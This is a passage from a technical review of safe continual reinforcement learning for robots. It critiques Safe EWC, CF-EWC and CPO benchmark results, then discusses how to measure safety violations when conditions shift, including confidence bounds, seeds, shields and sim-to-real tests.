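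$$r_{\text{Safe EWC}}(s,a) = r(s,a) - \beta\,c(s,a), \qquad \beta = 5.$$

This brings back the problem that a large enough reward can outweigh the penalty for a violation. The cheetah's reward per step is its speed minus a small term for effort. Ignoring effort, it receives 3.21 at the speed limit, so speeding increases its net reward only above 8.21 m/s. The value of $\beta$ comes from *On the Design of Safe Continual RL Methods*, in which Coursey, Quinones-Grueiro and Biswas (2025) divided the highest reward of an unconstrained agent by its highest cost. Their unconstrained agents ran at only about 5 m/s, so the penalty was large enough, but a faster robot would need a larger one.

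The second method, Cost-Fisher EWC (CF-EWC), leaves the reward alone and changes the stiffness of the springs. $F_i$ becomes the average of

$$\frac{g_{n,i}^2}{1+c_n},$$

where $c_n$ is the cost of the $n$th recorded step. A step with no cost counts in full, and one with the mug lying flat counts for only 1/91. The idea is to preserve the weights behind safe behaviour and let the agent overwrite those behind unsafe behaviour. (The published pseudocode for CF-EWC still subtracts the cost from the reward, but the text says that the method doesn't.)

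### Results on the cheetah and the ant

Coursey and colleagues compared the two methods with six others. PPO alone has no mechanism for safety or for preventing forgetting. Constrained policy optimization (CPO), PPO-Lag and CPPO-PID enforce a cost limit but do nothing to prevent forgetting. PPO-Lag adjusts a multiplier based on the current excess over the limit, and CPPO-PID also takes accumulated excess and rising costs into account. PPO+EWC and experience replay, which mixes old data into training, protect against forgetting but do not limit cost.

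The table shows the cheetah results. *Forgetting* is the drop in reward between the end of one visit to a task and the start of the next, as a share of what the agent had gained. *Total cost* is the cost of training on a task, averaged over visits. The plus-or-minus figures are standard deviations across five random seeds and all three tasks.

| Method | Final reward | Forgetting | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
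| PPO | 2,079 ± 559 | 0.242 | 7,368 ± 2,759 |
| CPO | 1,536 ± 120 | 0.588 | 496 ± 110 |
| PPO-Lag | 1,554 ± 335 | 0.284 | 831 ± 453 |
| CPPO-PID | 1,488 ± 330 | 0.242 | 577 ± 281 |
| PPO+EWC | 2,037 ± 556 | 0.242 | 6,423 ± 3,476 |
| Experience replay | 505 ± 295 | 0.173 | 667 ± 1,182 |
| Safe EWC | 1,631 ± 241 | 0.180 | 393 ± 452 |
| CF-EWC | 2,067 ± 610 | 0.221 | 6,294 ± 3,417 |

Safe EWC had the lowest cost, 95% below PPO's, but its reward was about a fifth lower than PPO's. Its advantage over CPO is small compared with the spread and depends on the task. On the intact robot, Safe EWC's cost was 433 and CPO's was 832, but without the front leg, Safe EWC's was 359 and CPO's was 39. Coursey and colleagues (2025) used different settings and found the opposite without the front leg, where Safe EWC's cost was 17 and CPO's was 630.

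It isn't clear that EWC contributes much to Safe EWC. On the cheetah, adding EWC to PPO left forgetting unchanged at 0.242. Adding the cost penalty as well reduced both forgetting and cost, but the experiments don't include PPO with the penalty but without EWC. The penalty may reduce forgetting by itself, since it rules out the fastest ways of running and so may make the policies for different tasks more similar.

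The published totals can't be converted into violation rates. By the stated definition, PPO's total of 20,007 on the intact cheetah would mean 2% of the million steps in each visit were unsafe. But PPO's final reward there was 3,892, which requires an average speed of at least 3.9 m/s if episodes last 1,000 steps, the simulator's default. At that speed, far more than 2% of steps should break the limit. The code may have added up averages over many steps instead of values from single steps. That wouldn't affect comparisons between methods.

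Safe EWC's lead is clearer on the ant. Its total cost was 312 ± 66, compared with 886 ± 86 for CPO and 9,181 ± 3,031 for PPO, and it earned about as much reward as CPO. Part of the lead comes from slow learning, because the EWC agents in the 2025 experiments moved too slowly to incur high costs for the first 4 to 5 million steps. But Safe EWC also had lower costs than CPO later.

The ant results provide little evidence about memory because most agents were still improving when the task changed, so they had little to forget. Many did better when they returned to a task. PPO's forgetting score was 0.022, lower than Safe EWC's 0.051, although PPO has no mechanism for remembering.

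### Safe but useless with the mug

The arm was much harder to control safely. Its cost figures have very wide spreads. PPO's standard deviation, for example, is more than twice its mean. Experience replay is missing because it ran out of memory on both the ant and the arm.

| Method | Success rate | Forgetting | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 89% | 0.440 | 112,210 |
| CPO | 85% | 0.560 | 68,818 |
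| PPO-Lag | 12% | 0.025 | 55,758 |
| CPPO-PID | 1% | −0.618 | 18,057 |
| PPO+EWC | 88% | 0.366 | 130,253 |
| Safe EWC | 14% | 0.070 | 25,014 |
| CF-EWC | 79% | 0.510 | 126,259 |

Safe EWC's cost was low mostly because it failed at the tasks, closing the tap 3% of the time and never closing the drawer. Its low forgetting score means little, because it had learned almost nothing it could forget. CPPO-PID's negative forgetting score is even less meaningful, because it is a tiny change in success divided by a tiny range.

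With Safe EWC, the arm fails 86% of the time, which makes it hard to accept Coursey and colleagues' claim that this method has the most favourable trade-off between success, forgetting and safety. On the button task, the only one it solved more than rarely, Safe EWC succeeded 39% of the time with a total cost of 42,172, while CPO succeeded every time with a cost of 8,388.

The settings may explain much of the failure. The penalty weight of 5 suited robots whose cost is at most 1 per step, but it subtracts 450 from the reward at every step when the mug is lying flat. An agent that receives these penalties while exploring may learn to keep away from the mug, and therefore from the goal behind it.

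The limit of 25 for the other safe methods also seems too strict. Coursey and colleagues justify it by saying a tilt of 25 degrees should be fine. But in a CMDP the limit applies to the episode's *total* cost, so a single step at 25 degrees reaches it. An episode of 500 steps could average only 0.05 degrees of tilt per step. The low success rates of PPO-Lag and CPPO-PID may therefore reflect this limit more than any basic conflict between safety and memory.

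### CPO's violations return on the second visit

The forgetting scores above don't measure safety, because they compare only rewards or success rates. The most direct evidence of whether an agent forgets to be safe is the arm's cost around each task change. CPO's cost jumped when the task switched from the tap to the button, although the rule about the mug had not changed. It jumped again when the button task returned after 4 million steps of training on the drawer and the tap.

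Coursey and colleagues conclude that CPO catastrophically forgets its safety constraint when the reward changes. But the arm had never reached for the button before the first jump, so that jump may have happened because the agent had not yet learned how to get past the mug on that route. The second jump is better evidence of forgetting, because the agent had already trained on the button task by then.

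CPO's update rule shows how this can happen. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) introduced CPO as a method that takes small steps and checks the cost limit at each one. From the current policy $\pi_k$, it looks for the policy $\pi$ with the highest expected reward such that

$$J_C(\pi_k) + \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\big[A_C^{\pi_k}(s,a)\big] \le d, \qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_k) \le \delta.$$

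$J_C(\pi_k)$ is the current policy's expected cost, and $A_C$ measures how much more an action will cost than that policy's average. The second condition keeps the new policy close to the old one. CPO estimates these quantities from the latest data. While the agent trains on the drawer task, that data contains no attempts to push the button, so an update can make the policy unsafe on the button task without affecting the estimated cost. When the button task returns, CPO can correct the policy only after collecting some unsafe data.

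Safe EWC had no such jump, but its total cost on the button task was five times CPO's. CPO's bursts of violations must therefore have been short compared with the 2-million-step visits, while Safe EWC's violations were spread out or came at other times. An operator who cares about the total would prefer CPO here. So might one who can supervise the robot closely only for a short time after each change, because CPO's bursts come during that time.

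### Why protecting low-cost weights did not preserve safety

CF-EWC had almost the same costs as PPO+EWC in all three benchmarks. Coursey and colleagues conclude that letting the agent forget weights linked to unsafe behaviour isn't enough to prevent later violations.

CF-EWC never penalises a violation on the current task. During the first task there are no earlier weights to protect, so it is identical to PPO, and the robot learns to run as fast as it can. CF-EWC then computes the importance of each weight from the final episode of that task, when the robot is probably speeding. If every recorded step has a cost of 1, the formula halves every term. This is the same as ordinary EWC with $\lambda$ cut in half, so it protects the speeding policy a little less firmly.

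Loosening a weight also doesn't push it in a safer direction. The next task's loss rewards speed, so the agent will use the loosened weight to run faster if it can. The same weights usually produce both safe and unsafe actions, so a network doesn't have separate weights for running at 3 m/s and at 4 m/s.

Even if EWC preserved a safe policy perfectly, it would preserve only the probability of each action in each state. When the robot loses a leg, the same actions have different effects, and the cost can change. Preserving a policy can therefore keep the agent safe only when old conditions return.

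In another experiment, moving Safe EWC's penalty from the reward to the training loss raised the cheetah's total cost from 393 to 6,423. Coursey and colleagues suggest that the penalty was too weak compared with the other terms. But the published results match those of PPO+EWC to the last digit, which suggests that the penalty had no effect. This would happen if the program added the recorded cost to the loss as a constant, because training follows the slope of the loss and adding a constant doesn't change the slope. The same number does have an effect in the reward, where it changes which actions the agent learns to prefer.

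### Announced changes and soft limits

EWC depends on task changes being announced, because it has to save the old weights before training overwrites them. If rain starts unannounced, training may already have overwritten the dry-road policy by the time the agent detects the change.

Some evidence suggests that an agent can do without a signal telling it which environment it is in. Kirkpatrick and colleagues used elastic weight consolidation (EWC) to train agents on sets of ten Atari games, in random order and with repeats. The agents had to infer which game they were playing, and telling them improved their scores only modestly. Without EWC, they never learned to play more than one game at a time. However, Atari games look completely different from one another, so the result may not carry over to changes that are harder to see, such as a wet road that a car can't distinguish from a dry one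 until it brakes.

Coursey and colleagues expect subtle changes to be harder to detect but to require less adaptation. In the 2025 paper, they report that when only quantities such as mass or friction changed, one policy could solve all the tasks, so the agent didn't need a special memory. Their results therefore apply best to sudden damage. Changes in friction can still require different behaviour in other tasks, as they do for the braking car.

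The safety constraints are also soft. With a hard constraint, forgetting would itself be a safety failure, and a single jump like CPO's could be unacceptable. The benchmarks keep the same rule in every task, although the definition allows it to change, so they don't test whether an agent can remember several speed limits and apply the right one.

### Keeping old data

All the methods Coursey and colleagues tested are *on-policy*, meaning they are designed to learn from data the current policy has just collected. *Off-policy* methods can reuse old data, which seems to protect them from forgetting for a while. In *Assessing Robustness to Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Nolle, Dusparic and colleagues (2026) trained agents on four parking tasks in a row, with spaces at different angles. PPO's success at the first task collapsed soon after the second began. SAC,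 an off-policy algorithm, stored its last million steps and kept succeeding at the first task until about step 1.25 million, by which time new data had begun to replace the old.

The agents did about as well when the four tasks alternated at random as when they trained on each task separately, so the networks had enough capacity for all four. EWC reduced PPO's forgetting only slightly. On the paper's measure of forgetting, an agent that masters every task and then loses all its earlier skills would score −1. PPO scored −0.904 without EWC and −0.764 with the best EWC settings. The measure is based on successful parking, so it doesn't distinguish crashes from harmless failures.

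Simply giving PPO old data doesn't solve the problem. Nolle and colleagues explain that data from outdated policies can mislead an on-policy update. This fits the cheetah results, where the agent using experience replay forgot the least but learned to run only slowly.

Training on old data can also directly preserve what an agent has learned about danger. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (2026) trains a network to predict whether the agent will stay safe. As the policy improves, unsafe transitions become rare, and a network trained mostly on safe ones may forget earlier kinds of failure. The method therefore stores safe and unsafe transitions separately and trains on samples from both. The paper applies this to changes in the policy, but the same approach could help when the environment changes, for example by keeping a car's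 wet-road skids in its training data through a dry summer.

### Remembering without task labels

*Online Reinforcement Learning in Non-Stationary Context-Driven Environments* (Hamadanian, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) presents locally constrained policy optimization (LCPO), which protects the policy's outputs instead of its weights. LCPO stores past experiences and selects those whose context differs from the current one. It then improves the policy on recent data while limiting how much each update can change the policy's behaviour on the selected experiences. When the car trains in the rain, for example, LCPO can freely change how it drives on wet roads but must leave its choices in stored dry-road situations almost unchanged.

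This requires no task labels or announced changes, but the agent must observe the context and have a way to tell when two contexts differ. If friction weren't among the car's inputs, samples from dry and wet roads could look identical, and the car couldn't change its behaviour on one without changing it on the other.

Hamadanian and colleagues tested LCPO on simulated robots, classic control problems and computer systems, using artificial and real records of changing contexts. It outperformed various baselines and did about as well as an agent trained in advance on all the contexts. The first version of the paper, *Locally Constrained Policy Optimization for Online Reinforcement Learning in Non-Stationary Input-Driven Environments* (2023), describes LCPO as an on-policy method, so an on-policy method can avoid severe forgetting.

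LCPO has no separate safety cost, however. Like EWC, it preserves unsafe behaviour as well as safe behaviour, so a cheetah that had learned to speed would keep speeding. Adding a cost limit to each update, as CPO does, might make the preserved behaviour safe, but Hamadanian and colleagues designed LCPO to preserve reward and did not test this combination.

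## How to measure safety when conditions shift

Safe EWC's robot arm had a low safety cost mainly because it rarely got past the mug to do its task. Other safety figures can be similarly misleading, especially when conditions change. An average can mix one dangerous context with many harmless ones, or the first moments after a change with a long calm period. A good test measures these cases separately and includes enough runs to reveal rare accidents.

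### What each measure counts

Suppose two cars, A and B, each make 100 drives of 1,000 steps. Car A follows too closely for one step in every drive. Car B follows too closely for 100 steps in a single drive. Both are unsafe in 0.1% of steps, and if each unsafe step has a cost of 1, both have a total cost of 100. But car A is unsafe at some point in every drive, and car B in only 1% of them.

| Measure | What it shows | What it can miss |
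|---|---|---|
| Violations per step | how much of the time the agent is unsafe | whether a few episodes contain most violations |
| Share of episodes with a violation | how likely a run is to go wrong | how long and how serious the violation is |
| Total cost | accumulated harm, if the cost reflects severity | whether it comes from one disaster or many small slips |
| Violation rate in the worst context | the most dangerous condition in the test | how common that condition is |
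| Severity | how much harm a violation does | how often violations happen |
| Intervention and fallback rates | how much the agent relies on its shield | whether the replacement actions are safe |

A collision count ignores severity. A car that brakes from 15 m/s with 20 metres of clear road ahead hits the obstacle at about 3 m/s if the friction coefficient is 0.55, at 9.4 m/s if it is 0.35, and at 13.6 m/s on ice. Each crash counts once, but the one on ice has about 20 times the kinetic energy of the one at 3 m/s.

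Intervention rates can give early warning of an unsafe policy. If a shield replaces 1% of actions on dry roads and 30% on wet ones, the policy is much less safe in the wet, even if no violation has happened yet. A low rate can mean either that the policy is safe or that the shield is failing to predict danger. Testers should separately count fallback actions, which are used when no action passes the shield's check, because the shield's guarantee usually doesn't cover those steps.

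### When failure looks like safety

Counting failed tasks as well as safety violations can expose agents that are safe only because they do nothing. *CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) counts an episode as a failure if the agent doesn't complete its task or if its total cost exceeds a budget. It tests simulated robots for 10,000 episodes in each condition. The table shows the results for a car robot with accurate sensors and with random noise scaled to 10% of each sensor's range.

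| Agent | Sensors | Over budget | Task failed | Either |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | accurate | 19.5% | 0.0% | 19.5% |
| PPO | noisy | 13.8% | 80.7% | 83.7% |
| PPO-Lag | accurate | 3.7% | 10.1% | 13.7% |
| PPO-Lag | noisy | 20.4% | 87.8% | 90.0% |

Sensor noise made PPO look safer when judged by cost alone, but the robot had mostly stopped completing its task. With accurate sensors, PPO-Lag exceeded the cost budget about a fifth as often as PPO, but with noisy sensors it did so more often than PPO.

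The combined figure counts a harmless failure to reach the goal the same as a harmful collision, so it can't replace the separate figures. An operator who can tolerate a robot that stops, but not one that hits people, needs to see all three figures.

### Averages over contexts

Suppose an agent has a violation in 20% of drives on ice and in none under 19 other road conditions. If all 20 conditions are equally common in the test, its average violation rate is 1%. The general formula is

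$$\bar v = \sum_c w_c v_c,$$

where $v_c$ is the violation rate in context $c$ and $w_c$ is the share of episodes in that context. If ice makes up a fifth of drives in a colder region, the average there is 4%, although the agent is the same. When a study gives the rate for each context, operators can calculate the average for their own conditions.

The worst context in a small test can look worse than it is. Suppose the true violation rate is 1% in each of 20 contexts, and testers run 15 episodes in each. They have a 95% chance of seeing at least one violation, and a single violation gives its context an apparent rate of 6.7%. Testers should therefore run new episodes in the worst context before concluding that it is more dangerous than the others.

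### Time since the change

Averages over time can also hide a burst of violations after a change. Suppose conditions change at the start of a 1,000-step episode, and the agent violates its safety requirement in 10% of the first 50 steps and 0.1% of the rest. That is about six violations, or 0.6% of steps. If violations were independent, 99.8% of such episodes would contain at least one. If the episode lasted 10,000 steps, the average would fall to 0.15%, although the agent would be just as dangerous after the change.

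A better method is to line up all episodes at the moment of change and plot the violation rate $v_k$ at each step $k$ afterwards. The number of extra violations per change is then

$$E = \sum_{k=1}^{K}(v_k - v_{\text{settled}}),$$

where $v_{\text{settled}}$ is the rate once the agent has adjusted and $K$ is how long adjustment takes. In the example, $E = 50 \times (0.1 - 0.001)$, or about five. The changes must be far enough apart for the agent to settle between them.

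Tomashevskiy's survey gives two conditions for safe adaptation: performance must return to normal quickly, and the agent must meet its safety constraints in the meantime. His formula for adjustment time covers only the first condition, because it measures when reward recovers. For example, a car may regain its normal speed long before it learns to keep a safe distance.

*A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (Wibowo, Santos and colleagues, 2026) proposes a score that combines performance before and after a change with how far and how quickly performance recovers. It reports the immediate drop separately, which would matter even more for safety, because a quick recovery doesn't undo a crash. In the paper's grid-world tests of performance, the ranking of three algorithms depended on which part of the problem changed.

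### How many episodes are enough

Even a test without violations leaves some risk. If the true violation rate is $p$, the chance of $n$ independent episodes without a violation is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives an upper limit at 95% confidence:

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

If a policy completes 300 independent episodes without a failure, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate is about 1%. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, gives limits of 5.8% after 50 trials without a failure and 13.9% after 20.

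Splitting the results by context makes each limit weaker. If the 300 episodes are divided equally among 20 contexts, each context has only 15, and its true rate could be as high as 18%. Reducing the limit to 1% in every context would take about 6,000 episodes. It would take nearly 12,000 for all 20 limits to hold together with 95% confidence, because each extra limit adds another chance of error.

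GS and colleagues make this correction across nine noise settings. They also use a version of the upper limit on the failure rate that allows for some failures, and accept an agent only if this limit is at most 5%. One agent failed in 4.6% of 10,000 episodes but was rejected because its upper limit was 5.1%.

Bounds on average cost, the quantity a CMDP constrains, can be much looser. If testers know only that an episode's cost lies between 0 and 1,000, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound, adds a margin of about 12 to the measured average, even after 10,000 episodes. Testers could then confirm a limit of 25 only if the measured average were below 13. GS and colleagues applied the same inequality to reward, assuming a wide range. For agents with an average reward of about 26, it guaranteed only that the true average was above −274.

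Comparing two methods also takes many episodes. *Physical AI* calculates that distinguishing success rates of 60% and 70% takes about 356 trials per policy, for a test with a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The same formula gives about 2,300 trials per policy for distinguishing violation rates of 1% and 2%.

### What counts as an independent test

All these calculations assume independent episodes. *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), a benchmark for industrial robots, starts each job in the state the previous one left behind. It recommends treating whole runs as the statistical unit, or otherwise allowing for the dependence between jobs. If a robot does 300 jobs in 15 runs, and the jobs in a run tend to fail together, the evidence may be closer to 15 independent tests than to 300.

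How well a test supports claims about new conditions also depends on how many conditions it includes. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) argues that, for robot hands, support for a claim about unfamiliar objects depends on the number of objects tested, not the number of attempts. Similarly, 1,000 drives on three new road surfaces give a precise result for those three surfaces but little information about a fourth.

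Results also vary between training runs. Two agents trained with the same algorithm can behave differently because training involves random choices, which depend on a number called the seed. GS and colleagues trained one agent per algorithm, so their 10,000 episodes measure that agent's safety precisely but can't show how safe another agent trained the same way would be.

Three seeds are still too few to measure safety reliably. If one training run in five produces a dangerous agent, there is a 51% chance that none of the three runs will produce one. If three agents have violation rates of 1%, 2% and 3%, the usual 95% confidence interval for the average rate extends from below zero to about 4.5%.

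In *CRAX*, Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) measured how the number of seeds affects uncertainty in the final score by training eight algorithms with 20 seeds on each of eight simulated tasks. On average, the 95% interval was about ±90% of the mean with two seeds, ±40% with three and ±22% with five. On two tasks, the interval was narrower with three seeds than with 20 because the first few runs happened to agree, so a narrow interval from three seeds can be due to chance.

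### Ways to change the test conditions

The easiest test uses new values inside the training range. For a car trained at friction coefficients of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, this could be a test at 0.4. Moeini and colleagues ran this kind of test with new speed limits, and they describe it as easier than their tests with goals and obstacles in new places.

Testing with values outside the training range shows where safety breaks down. *RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark with 273 test configurations, sorts many of its changes into four levels of severity. For example, gravity differs from normal by 10% at the mildest level and 40% at the most severe. A simulated humanoid trains with friction between 0.2 and 1.1 and action delays of 20 to 60 milliseconds, and is then tested with friction of 0.1 or a delay of 80 milliseconds.

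Changing conditions more often tests how well the agent recovers, and FC-Goal's experiments did this by lowering context persistence. In the example with five extra violations per change, 10,000 steps contain about 15 violations with one change and about 60 with ten. If conditions change every 50 steps, the agent never settles, and the total rises to about 1,000.

Testing an agent on a new layout shows whether it has learned to avoid obstacles or only memorised a safe route. *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trains an agent on a grid with a clear path through the middle, then blocks that path with obstacles. An agent could estimate friction perfectly and still fail this test, so testers should change the layout and the physics separately before changing both together.

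Abrupt changes within an episode test context inference most directly, because they make the agent's recent history misleading. *RobustRLlib* includes sudden pushes to a hopping robot and motors that gradually lose a fifth of their strength. For a method that infers the context, the best test would be a lasting change at a random time, so that the agent can't learn when to expect it. Run and Ding also recommend varying how easily the agent can observe a change. Comparing announced changes with hidden ones would show how many violations come from slow detection.

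Real conditions often change in several ways at once. When *RobustRLlib* combined changes to physics, sensors and timing, the two strongest algorithms each scored less than half their normal level. The combination was worse than any single change.

### Separating context inference from the safety layer

A context-aware shield can reduce violations simply because it is a shield. To find out whether inferring the context helps, testers need to compare versions that differ only in what the shield knows. Suppose a test on wet roads gives these results:

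| Version | Violation rate | Average speed |
|---|---|---|
| Policy without a shield | 10% | 15 m/s |
| Shield that assumes average friction | 4% | 14 m/s |
| Shield that assumes the worst friction | 0.5% | 8 m/s |
| Shield that infers friction | 2% | 13 m/s |
| Shield that receives the true friction | 1% | 13 m/s |

In this invented example, an ordinary shield lowers the violation rate by 6 percentage points, and inferring friction lowers it by another 2. Perfect inference would lower it by 1 more. The last percentage point must have another cause, such as a planning horizon that is too short. The worst-case shield is the safest but also by far the slowest, so it would rank first in a comparison that left out speed.

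An agent that receives the true context isn't always the best possible agent. When the context is outside the training range, the agent's network gets a value it wasn't trained on and may respond badly.

Some of the main comparisons for the methods above leave out part of this series. The baselines for Kwon, Topcu and colleagues' adaptive shield had access to the true parameters but had no shield, and LILAC+ never had to infer the context.

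Comparing an adaptive shield with a simple one can show when each works better. In their diabetes tests, Kwon, Lamp and Feng compared their predictive shield with one that used fixed rules about glucose and insulin. The fixed rules often made control worse than having no shield. They gave a large insulin dose for high glucose, which pushed glucose too low, then recommended food, which pushed it up again. But when the underlying policy was very poor, the fixed rules could do better than the predictive shield, which only adjusts the policy's choices.

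The baselines also need careful tuning, because a new method can easily look better than a baseline with poor settings. In Tomilin and colleagues' experiments, changing one general training setting raised the reward of three safe algorithms on a pushing task from 25–34 to about 81.

### Safe with one patient, unsafe with the next

Kwon, Lamp and Feng's benchmark shows how far safety can fall when conditions change. They trained each policy on one simulated patient and tested it on others with the same type of diabetes. The targets were glucose in the healthy range more than 80% of the time and a clinical risk index below 5. The table shows the results for four of the eight algorithms when run without a shield.

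| Algorithm | Time in range, training patient | Time in range, new patients | Risk index, training patient | Risk index, new patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 87.3% | 76.7% | 4.1 | 5.7 |
| FOCOPS | 88.1% | 75.4% | 3.5 | 6.3 |
| PPO-Lag | 85.3% | 75.2% | 4.1 | 6.2 |
| PCPO | 36.7% | 38.8% | 20.3 | 20.0 |

Seven of the eight algorithms met both targets on average with the training patient, but none of those seven met either target with new patients. Only PCPO did better with new patients, so a study that reported only the change would have ranked it first. But PCPO did so poorly with both the training patient and new patients that its slight improvement is meaningless.

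The tests on new patients lasted seven days, while training episodes lasted one, so some of the decline may come from the longer period. The tests also included only nine new patients for each type of diabetes. Even if those nine were a random sample and a policy had been safe for all of them, it could still be unsafe for up to 28% of similar patients.

One measure isn't enough to judge safety. For patients with type 2 diabetes and no insulin pump, adding the predictive shield raised PPO-Lag's time in range by 4.5 percentage points but also made glucose levels more variable, which carries its own medical risks.

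### From simulation to real robots

A simulator never matches a real robot exactly, so even a first deployment is a change of conditions. As, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *SPiDR*, add a safeguard to domain randomization. They raise the safety cost wherever the simulated versions of the physics disagree about what will happen next:

$$\tilde c(s,a) = c(s,a) + \lambda \sum_j \mathrm{Var}(s'_{1,j},\dots,s'_{n,j}).$$

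Here $s'_{i,j}$ is the $j$th number in the next state that version $i$ predicts, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. The policy therefore learns to avoid situations where the simulator may be wrong. As and colleagues prove that the expected cost on the real robot stays within the limit if the penalty is large enough to cover the gap between simulation and reality. They can't measure that gap in advance, so they have to choose $\lambda$ without knowing whether it is large enough.

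The SPiDR paper tested policies on a remote-controlled race car, with five trials per policy, and on a four-legged Unitree Go1 robot, with ten. Ordinary domain randomization met the cost limit in simulation but greatly exceeded it on both robots. SPiDR stayed within the limit on both. On the Go1, it completed every trial without falling, while RAMU, another robust method, followed its commands in only 12% of trials and fell in the rest.

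*RobustRLlib* tested SPiDR in simulation on a robot arm that had to open a drawer without straining its joints, under conditions outside the training range. SPiDR and a policy trained with ordinary domain randomization both succeeded in about 99.6% of episodes, but SPiDR stayed within the cost budget in 84% of episodes, while the other policy never did. SPiDR's guarantee applies to average cost, so it allows some episodes to exceed the budget.

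Tests on real machines are usually too small to reveal rare accidents. *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026) gives 95% intervals for sets of ten trials. With no failures, the true failure rate could be as high as 28%, and with two, anywhere from 6% to 51%. These are the crash counts from the real quadcopter tests of ETSO and SafeOpt, and the two intervals overlap widely. *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (2024) advises researchers to state the number of trials as well as the percentage.
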